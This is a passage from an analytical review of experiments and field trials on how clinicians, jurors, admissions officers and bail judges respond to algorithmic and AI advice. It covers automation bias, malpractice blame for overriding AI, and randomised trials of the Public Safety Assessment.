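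The procedures differed as well. Participants in Küper and colleagues' study gave their own rating just before seeing the advice, could still see that rating on the screen afterwards, and knew roughly how often the AI would be wrong. The radiologists in the mammography and aneurysm experiments first saw a series of cases in which the tool was right. Any of these differences could have affected how much people deferred. The order of advice and judgment does seem to matter. In the skin-disease study of primary care providers and lay people, both groups did worse after wrong advice when they saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own answer.

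### When the patients contradict the tool

In all of these experiments, the case itself contained the evidence against the advice. In practice, clinicians may discover that a tool is wrong only by noticing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors, to test whether the doctors would notice.

Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to how patients responded. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or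 without it. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients who received it | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients who received it | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

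The doctors' treatment choices helped hide the error in the labels. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" would recover, against 48% of those labelled "lowly sensitive", because more of the first group received the drug. A doctor who looked only at each group's recovery rate would think the labels were right. To find the error, she would have had to compare treated patients across the two groups. Because the doctors believed the labels, they withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients in the "lowly sensitive" group. About nine of these would have recovered with the drug, compared with about three without it.

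This explanation does not work for the second experiment, in which 70% of each group recovered whatever the doctor did. The average doctor left about 19 of the "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. That was a strong hint that the drug did nothing, but doctors still rated it moderately effective. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, in which people who often give a treatment and often see a recovery credit the treatment.

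The researchers acknowledge a more charitable reading. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These doctors knew nothing about the disease, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, so following its labels was a reasonable way to begin. The final ratings are harder to defend because the doctors had just seen the drug's results. The effect may also have little to do with AI. The researchers had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public in experiments that did not present the labels as an AI's work, and the doctors' views of AI did not predict how often they gave the drug.

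Doctors in these experiments had to work out for themselves that the AI was wrong. In a pilot experiment by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the software showed participants whether each recommendation was right immediately after they accepted or rejected it. The researchers used ChatGPT to write 21 short cases with recommendations, and a physician reviewed them. All 59 nurses and 9 physicians saw 21 cases each, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

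Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since about 66% of their decisions were correct and accepting every recommendation would have made only 48% correct. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations before learning the answer. But their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the whole series, even though they kept learning that the AI had been wrong, and in one of the two sets of cases it did not fall at all. Most of the participants were nurses, and Choudhury and colleagues did not intend to test their diagnostic ability, so the 50% figure is weak evidence of how often doctors would accept wrong advice.

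### From planted errors to the clinic

Most of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a hospital would knowingly tolerate: 30% of the later mammograms, half of the aneurysm scans and half of the altered set of recommendations in Pakistan. In Hedman and colleagues' experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16. By the formula at the start of this section, a tool with the same effects would help on balance as long as it was wrong less than half of the time. For the dermatologists, who gained 3 points from right advice and lost 7 from wrong advice, the limit would be 30%. Many tools are wrong less often than that, so by this calculation a clinic could see automation bias every day and still make better diagnoses with the tool than without it.

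The formula treats *g* and *h* as fixed, but they may not be. Clinicians might check advice less carefully when it is wrong once in 200 cases than when it is wrong once in three, so each error would mislead more of them. The formula also counts all mistakes equally. A tool that prevents ten unnecessary scans and causes one missed cancer raises accuracy but may not benefit patients.

High error rates also occur outside experiments. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The AI was highly sensitive to cancer, but it had named the final laboratory diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases. This was partly deliberate, since its designers preferred it to call a lesion a melanoma even if the chance was small. Aneurysm software also produces many false alarms, because aneurysms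 are rare. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have one, and that the software detects 91.2% of these and correctly clears 83.5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, it would then flag 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 162 of the 980 without. Only about one flagged patient in ten would have an aneurysm. (The paper gives the figure as one in nine, apparently because it divides the true alarms by the false ones instead of by all the alarms.) Clinicians can learn to discount errors this frequent and one-sided more easily than errors scattered at random.

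Some features of the experiments probably made wrong advice look more dangerous than it is. The Swedish participants had 30 seconds for each photograph and could not test how the eardrum moved, which is important for detecting fluid. No doctor could question a patient, order a blood test or ask a colleague. Clinicians mainly use these methods to get information that the tool lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, so the experiments removed many of the usual good reasons to depart from its advice. Other features had the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues suspect that their readers were more thorough than usual because they knew they were looking for aneurysms, and a radiologist with many scans to finish may have less time to question the advice. Sánchez reviewed both trials and reading experiments and concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs,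 and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

For consensus-trained systems, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. In the aneurysm experiment, two neuroradiologists decided which aneurysms were real, and a more definitive examination was available for only one of the 20 scans. In the eardrum experiment, two general practitioners and an ear, nose and throat specialist agreed on the diagnoses using additional test results. "Wrong" advice in both experiments therefore meant advice that departed from an expert consensus, and clinicians who accepted it moved away from the usual answer. But a consensus-trained system is more likely to fail by giving the usual answer when that answer is wrong.

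Planted errors are a poor guide to how clinicians would handle an error that the software had learned from their own profession. A neuroradiologist can dismiss a false alarm because she has learned that the shape on the scan is a normal loop in a blood vessel. If the profession had misunderstood that shape and the software had learned the same misunderstanding, her training would lead her to agree with it. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study of written cases that comes a little closer, because its AI made systematic errors. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw the biased predictions. But the researchers had designed the bias, and clinicians had no particular reason to share it.

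## Experiments on blame for departing from advice

Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said legal risk would push them to follow up a flagged finding they doubted. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, such a fear is enough to make people disregard useful information of their own. Whether the fear is realistic depends on how others judge a professional who departs from advice and turns out to be wrong.

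A doctor can harm a patient by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. If the injury is the same and the doctor took equal care, it isn't obvious why people should blame the doctor more for one mistake than the other.

### Missed diagnoses and mock jurors

In 2025 the psychologist Michael Bernstein, his colleague Grayson Baird and others asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors, in an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. About half read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the rest about one who missed a cancer. Each participant saw one of five versions of the case and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The table shows how many sided with the patient, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist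 misses, who's at fault?*

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors' support for the radiologist was about 17 percentage points lower in the first case and 14 in the second when the radiologist overruled a correct alarm than when there was no AI. Support did not change significantly when the radiologist agreed with an AI that was also wrong, so jurors apparently did not treat the AI's mistake as much of an excuse. That is a little surprising, since bad advice can cause a miss. In the reading experiment *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists' false negative rate was 2.7%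 without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality.

Information about error rates helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, they no longer judged a radiologist who overruled a correct alarm significantly more harshly than one who had no AI. The changes in the cancer case were only 6 or 7 points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 136 people in each group.

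Bernstein suggests in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people have "magical thinking about AI" and become more forgiving when they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, from which jurors learn that the AI is almost always right when it clears a scan. Jurors may instead have used the AI's result as evidence of how hard the scan was to read. If a tool that rarely misses anything missed this bleed, a careful radiologist could have missed it too. And if half of a tool's alarms are false, any one alarm is a weak warning. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling some jurors that the AI misses many bleeds. On Bernstein's account, this should help a radiologist who missed the same bleed as the AI. If jurors are judging the difficulty of the scan, it should help much less.

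Jurors may not get the context they need to interpret these figures. If 2% of patients have a condition, a useless tool that clears everybody will be wrong about only 2% of the scans it clears, so an error rate of 1% is less impressive than it sounds. Jurors also see the one alarm that was correct and none of the false ones that the radiologist rightly dismissed. In ordinary use, about nine in ten alarms from the aneurysm software in the previous section would be false, and that figure would probably be a stronger defence than the 50% these participants heard.

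### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues returned to the brain-bleed case in 2026 with 282 new participants. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving t-PA, a drug that makes bleeding worse. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the radiologist in one version read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while the radiologist in the other read it both before and after seeing the result.

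When the case described a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when it described a double reading. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that 53% is close to the level without AI, so the second reading seems to have removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

The radiologist who read the scan twice had made more effort, and had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't show which of these influenced the jurors, and the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, acknowledges that giving an interpretation before using the AI may be enough. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice but only after seeing the AI's alarm, would help settle this. The answer matters to hospitals because a second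 reading takes time. The penalty also affects patients. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary follow-up tests.

### The same treatment, with and without the tool's support

The radiologist who agreed with the AI may have reached the same answer independently, so these cases don't cleanly compare following wrong advice with rejecting right advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, made the choice explicit. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the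 doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so Tobia and colleagues describe the advice as wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when the doctor rejected it.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side. The table gives average ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

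| Dose given | AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

Comparing rows with the same dose shows the effect of the advice. In 2020, Americans rated both the standard dose and the high dose 1.22 points less reasonable when the AI had recommended the other. In each comparison, the doctor gave the same amount of the same drug, the patient was harmed, and only the AI's advice differed.

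Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated this result. They found the same pattern among Americans, but both differences had shrunk to 0.42 points, perhaps because attitudes to AI had changed or because the samples and the question were slightly different. Going against the AI clearly affected German doctors' ratings only for the high dose, and German adults' ratings only for the standard dose. Nearly all the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so most groups leaned towards calling the decision reasonable even when the doctor had rejected the advice.

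None of these malpractice experiments varied how the fictional AI was trained, but their results imply that a consensus-trained tool would leave doctors less room to choose a treatment without blame than an outcome-trained one. A tool that has learned what doctors usually prescribe will nearly always recommend the standard dose, so anyone who departs from it goes against both the software and normal practice. That combination is in the bottom row, which has the lowest rating in every column. An outcome-trained tool might sometimes recommend something unusual, and Tacconelli and colleagues found that accepting or rejecting such advice made little difference to the ratings. The size of the difference between the tools is uncertain, because giving five times the normal dose against advice is a drastic departure, and people might be more tolerant of a small adjustment.

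### Older decision aids

Experiments on simpler software found a similar asymmetry, but its form varied. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates to judge doctors whose decisions had ended badly. Doctors who followed a computer aid received less blame than those who had none, even if they had followed it against their own opinion. Doctors who defied it received about as much blame as those without an aid. Bernstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI mainly increased blame for people who overruled it. Both patterns give doctors a reason to comply, but only the one in Bernstein's experiment leaves doctors who overrule the software worse off than if they had none.

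The most realistic of these experiments found the weakest effect. For *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) sent a national sample of American adults a DVD of a malpractice trial about possible appendicitis. The doctor's use of a scoring aid did not affect whether jurors thought he had met the standard of care. Among jurors who thought he had not, those who had seen him defy the aid wanted a heavier punishment. An earlier conference abstract based on 655 usable responses, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), had also reported an effect on the verdict when the aid pointed to appendicitis and the doctor ignored it. The 2008 paper's conclusion is more reassuring, and suggests that an aid may influence the verdict less in a detailed trial than in a one-page story.

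### Punishing selfish choices

All these participants paid nothing to give their opinions, whereas Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) charged people for punishing others in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, to choose one option or the other. Another 633 Americans then saw what kind of advice each decision-maker had received and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, with each point spent taking three from the decision-maker.

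| Average points spent on punishing | After selfish advice | No advice | After generous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish choice | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Generous choice | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Participants judged a selfish choice less harshly when it followed bad advice and more harshly when it went against good advice. The punishment did not differ significantly between advice from a person and advice from GPT-4, although participants assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to GPT-4 when the decision-maker had followed the advice.

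This is a reason to doubt that the radiologists' penalty depends on exaggerated faith in AI. Jurors might blame a radiologist just as much for overruling a colleague's correct reading. The comparison is loose, because advice about generosity carries a moral expectation, while a flag on a scan is a factual claim. None of the malpractice experiments here included a human adviser, so they can't show whether ignoring an AI's warning draws more blame than ignoring a person's.

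The experiment by Leib and colleagues also comes closest to testing what happens to people who reject wrong advice. None of the malpractice studies covers a professional who was right to reject advice, because they all begin with an injured patient, and correctly ignoring a false alarm usually leads to neither an injury nor a lawsuit. In the punishment experiment, people who chose generously after selfish advice had rejected advice that most observers would call bad. Participants still punished them slightly more than people who had made the same choice without advice, by about 0.3 points out of 20.

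Such a small difference might not matter in practice, and nothing later proved these decision-makers right, as a follow-up scan might for a radiologist. But a professional's incentive to use independent judgment depends on the credit for good overrides as well as the blame for bad ones. An experiment could show hospital managers a radiologist who dismisses an AI's false alarm, so the patient gets a needed drug in time, and ask them to rate her against a radiologist who had no AI.

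### What clinicians have to fear

The mock jurors gave their verdicts individually, without deliberating. Except in the filmed appendicitis trial, they read only a short account and did not hear from a patient or an expert witness. Participants in the double-reading experiment received a two-sentence definition of the duty of care, but no instructions from a judge. Deliberation might make the penalty larger. If juries of twelve were drawn at random from the people who judged the brain-bleed case, a majority would initially favour the patient about 56% of the time without AI, and about 92% of the time after the radiologist had overruled a correct alarm. If juries tended to settle on their first majority, a moderate difference between individuals would become a large difference between verdicts. But a single juror who pointed out that AI raises false alarms might persuade the rest. Most malpractice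 claims never reach a jury, though lawyers will consider the likely verdict when they settle.

The experiments also measure blame only after harm has occurred, but a doctor's legal risk depends on the chance of harm as well, as Tobia and colleagues point out. Suppose that jurors would find against 50% of doctors who harmed a patient by following wrong advice and 73% of those who did so by rejecting right advice, as in the brain-bleed case. If injured patients were equally likely to sue, departing from the advice would still lower a doctor's legal risk if it cut the chance of harm by more than about 31%. A doctor who knows of a drug allergy that the tool missed should therefore have little to fear, though the penalty matters more when her reasons are good but not decisive.

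Some clinicians worry that overriding decision-support software exposes them to legal liability. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had access to brain-bleed software in their routine work. Twenty-one (32%) said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it, and one respondent wrote that it could potentially "frame" them. Only two said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression.

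The survey did not cover whether this fear changed their reports or led them to order more tests. Twenty said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, but that could reflect ordinary doubt. The sample was also small and came from a single practice. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* raised the same problem about psychiatric care, where they may learn something from talking with a patient that a suicide-risk score does not show. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

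## Randomised trials inside working institutions

The experiments in the previous sections used invented or old cases, so the participants' answers could not affect a real patient or defendant. Few institutions have let researchers randomise the advice that staff see while they make real decisions. A university admissions office did so with a consensus-trained system, and courts in Wisconsin and Utah with an outcome-trained one.

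### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at a highly selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Like many others, the university had made standardised tests optional during the pandemic, just as applications were rising, and it wanted another signal to help its officers decide where to spend their time. The researchers trained models on the university's past admissions decisions, much as Dawes had done in Oregon half a century earlier. The models estimated each applicant's chance of admission from grades, courses, essays, activities and personal details. Officers saw the estimate as a score from 1 to 10, with each score covering about a tenth of applicants.

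To find out whether the scores affected decisions, the researchers built two models in the same way, one from the previous year's decisions and the other from the previous two years'. They then chose at random which model's score the officers would see for each of 19,545 applications. They did not raise some scores and lower others, because that would have knowingly put some applicants at a disadvantage. The second model had been slightly more accurate in tests, but its older data might have made it less suitable for the new year, so neither was clearly better. No score admitted or rejected anyone automatically, and an ethics board approved the study.

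Lee and colleagues accept that the design had a "real consequence" for applicants whose displayed score was the lower of the two. The best defence of the design is that a university using only one of the models would have exposed applicants to the same arbitrariness without learning whether it mattered.

The experiment measured what the paper calls algorithmic sensitivity:

algorithmic sensitivity = chance of admission if officers see the higher score − chance of admission if they see the lower score

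Both chances refer to the same group, the applicants whose two scores differ. If officers would admit 40% of that group after seeing the higher scores and 30% after seeing the lower ones, algorithmic sensitivity is 10 percentage points. The measure can be calculated without knowing which applicants deserved a place, so a value of zero does not show that the officers judged well.

The models scored 73.2% of applicants differently, by about two points on average. Among these 14,305 applicants, officers admitted 4.4% of those for whom they saw the higher score and 4.0% of those for whom they saw the lower one. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33.

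The estimated effect of 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33) is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 1.07 points. Since officers admitted only about 4% of this group, the higher score could have changed an applicant's chances by anywhere from a 6% reduction to a 27% increase, in relative terms. At the top of that range, officers would have admitted roughly 75 more of the approximately 7,150 applicants shown with the lower score if they had seen the higher one. The trial therefore rules out officers simply following the score, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to a borderline applicant.

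If officers had relied heavily on the scores, the effect should have been larger when the models disagreed more. Lee and colleagues found no consistent pattern, but their breakdown contains a sign error. For applicants whom the first model scored higher, it subtracts the admission rate under the higher score from the rate under the lower one. The error does not affect the overall estimate of 0.42. The table below recalculates the results from the admission rates in the paper, combining the two groups. It leaves out 55 applicants with larger gaps between the two models' scores.

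| Gap between the scores | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 462 | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 164 | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The corrected figures still show no steady trend. Officers admitted more applicants shown with the higher score at a gap of three but far fewer at a gap of five, where they admitted one shown with the higher score and eleven shown with the lower. Either difference would be surprising on its own, and no simple account of reliance explains both. Picking rows after seeing the results is also an unreliable way to find an effect. But gaps of two and three cover over 40% of the applicants whose scores differed, and both rows suggest some influence, so the null result is less secure than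 the paper suggests.

The same sign error affects a check on the 3,561 strongest applicants, whose scores differed and included at least one 9 or 10. The paper reports an average effect of −0.5 percentage points, but its admission rates imply about +0.5. With a standard error of roughly one point, neither estimate would be distinguishable from zero.

### What the admissions trial could not detect

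Officers admitted more of the applicants with high displayed scores, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores were "consequential inputs" to the decisions. That doesn't follow, because a model trained on an office's past decisions should predict its next ones even if nobody looks at the scores.

The trial also had no group of applicants whom officers assessed without a score, so it can show whether the choice between the two models mattered, but not whether having a model at all did. Suppose past officers undervalued applicants who had left school to care for a relative. Both models would probably learn to give such applicants low scores, and officers might then pass over them more often than they would have without a score. Because the two scores would be equally low, algorithmic sensitivity would be zero. This shared pull towards past decisions is the main worry about consensus-trained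 systems, and the design could not detect it. Detecting it would require a third group with no score and some way to judge whether the decisions in that group were better.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a difference of one or two points as unimportant. If the second explanation is right, a score of 2 instead of 9 might still change a decision, but the models' scores rarely differed by that much. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject, so the results may not apply to a tool that recommends a decision.

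### The Public Safety Assessment

Researchers funded by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from records of which past defendants missed court or were arrested again after release, so it is an outcome-trained system. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violence. A separate set of local rules turns the scores into a bail recommendation, so the recommendation reflects the county's policies as well as the data.

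*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, which enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest there, a commissioner decides whether the defendant can leave on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or must first deposit cash. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the commissioner a printout only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so nobody could steer a case into either group.

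In 1,891 cases from the first year, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 74.8% of defendants without the printout and 74.4% with it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. But a tool that encourages leniency in some cases and strictness in others can change many decisions without changing the average. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including decisions the commissioner made without seeing it.

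| PSA recommendation | Decision matched it, printout withheld | Decision matched it, printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the printout raised the commissioner's agreement with the PSA's recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The commissioner still overrode the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown, and about 70% of those overrides were more lenient than the recommendation.

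Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the extra agreement improved decisions. They could not observe how defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment let them compare the two groups' error rates without this information. The share of defendants who would have behaved well on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. The difference in error rates then depends only on the defendants who did receive signature bonds, whose behaviour the courts recorded. They found no significant improvement in accuracy.

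Following every recommendation would have led to worse decisions than the commissioner made, with or without the printout. In particular, it would have meant imposing cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. This suggests that the overrides, taken together, improved on the recommendations, though it does not show which overrides were warranted.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results from all 30 months of cases and a two-year follow-up. The PSA shifted decisions towards its recommendations by a modest but statistically significant amount. Among defendants who scored 5 for risk of a new crime, for instance, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. But the researchers found no significant change in missed court dates, new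 crimes, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it.

Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and they estimate that the bail decision would have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, the trial was poorly suited to detecting either harm or benefit, because even much worse bail decisions would barely have changed the crime figures.

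An earlier report on the trial bears more directly on independent judgment. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, found that the type and amount of bail varied less when the printout was available, an effect they describe as strong. The lost variation may have included both inconsistency of the kind that Goldberg's formulas removed and responses to facts that the PSA does not cover, such as a defendant's job or family in the county, but the trial can't separate the two.

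One commissioner heard the great majority of the cases, so the results are weak evidence of how other officials would respond. He told the researchers that he got better at guessing the scores he had not been shown as he grew familiar with the PSA. If those guesses affected his decisions, the two groups became more alike and the trial understated the tool's influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the design of such a trial can change the estimated effect on decisions.

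The commissioner also called the PSA "the best tool I have" and said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, court attendance or time in jail. He had evidently not learned from using it how little it was achieving.

### Bail decisions from a paper file

A related trial in four Utah counties covered more cases, but the judges had less information. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from that trial. The judges held no hearings. They worked from the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal records they chose to look up and, for a randomly selected group of defendants, the PSA.

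Utah's judges were usually harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County commissioner had usually been more lenient. The Utah judges released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA and 24% when they did. The paper's figures imply that agreement with the recommendation rose from about 42% to 48%, a similar increase to Wisconsin's. When they had the PSA, the judges still overrode it in about half of the cases, mostly by requiring cash bail from people it recommended releasing.

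*Triage Score* explains why agreeing with a risk-based recommendation does not necessarily improve a judge's decision. A risk score estimates what a defendant would do if released without bail, but not whether bail would prevent it. A defendant who is likely to reoffend with or without bail gets a high score, but bail would achieve nothing. A judge who recognises such a case has a good reason to depart from the recommendation even if the score is accurate.

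### Why officials may move less than laboratory participants

The officials in these trials seem to have changed their judgments much less than the members of the public in Green and Chen's experiment, but the results are not directly comparable. Green and Chen measured changes in numerical estimates, while the trials measured changes in final decisions, and a judge can revise an estimate substantially without switching between release and bail. The admissions trial also compared one score with another, which should produce a smaller effect than comparing a score with no score.

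Part of the gap may still be real. The explanations that follow are interpretation, because none of the trials varied the officials' training, the information in their files or their duty to explain their decisions.

Admissions officers had essays and letters of recommendation to read, and the models had not used the letters. When a file already gives an officer several reasons to admit someone, one more number should matter less than it does to a laboratory participant who has only a short profile. Experience may also reduce the number's influence. The officers had their own standards for judging applicants, and the output of a model trained on their office's past decisions would mostly match what they already thought.

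They also had little to fear from ignoring the score. It did not recommend an action, so they could not go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong, and the university treated discretion as a normal part of the job. Recommendation dependence was therefore probably close to zero.

The bail trials fit this account only in part. In Dane County, the commissioner often asked lawyers to explain why their proposals differed from the PSA printout, and he usually mentioned it when he announced his decision. The PSA did change decisions there, as one would expect if officials are reluctant to depart from its advice openly. But Utah's judges, who had little information in their files and no lawyers arguing in front of them, overrode the PSA about twice as often as the commissioner did. Officials therefore don't need a detailed file to resist advice. Utah's judges may have had a firm habit of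 demanding cash bail, in which case their overrides would reflect that habit more than attention to the individual case.

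## Court and agency records of how often people override

The Dane County results come largely from one commissioner. Ordinary court records cover hundreds of officials over several years, but the advice in them was not randomly assigned. Researchers therefore look for a change in the law, a cut-off in a score or a clerical mistake that gave similar cases different advice. Most of the tools in these records are outcome-trained. Sentencing guidelines are the main exception, because they are often based on the sentences that earlier judges imposed.

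### A new recommendation for Kentucky's judges

Judges in Kentucky usually set bail over the phone. A court employee interviews the defendant and describes the case to the judge within 24 hours, and the judge decides in a few minutes. From March 2011, the employee calculated the defendant's risk with a new version of a checklist, which the state had fitted to its own records of missed court dates and new arrests. The checklist's 12 questions gave a score from 0 to 24, but judges heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

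In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to estimate the effect of adding the recommendation to risk scores that judges could already get. About 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but before the law judges had allowed release without money bail in only 32% of cases.

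Albright's first method compares the change in leniency towards low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change towards high-risk defendants. Any other cause of leniency that summer, such as full jails, should have affected both groups. Leniency towards low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points more, an increase of about 50% on the earlier rate of 31%. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Their trends matched before the law, but the records cover less than three months of that period because the state had changed the checklist in March.

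The second method compares defendants on either side of the cut-off. Someone who scores 13 is about as risky as someone who scores 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law took effect, judges were lenient 12.7 percentage points more often just below the cut-off than just above it. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points, partly because judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% leniency rate for defendants who scored 14.

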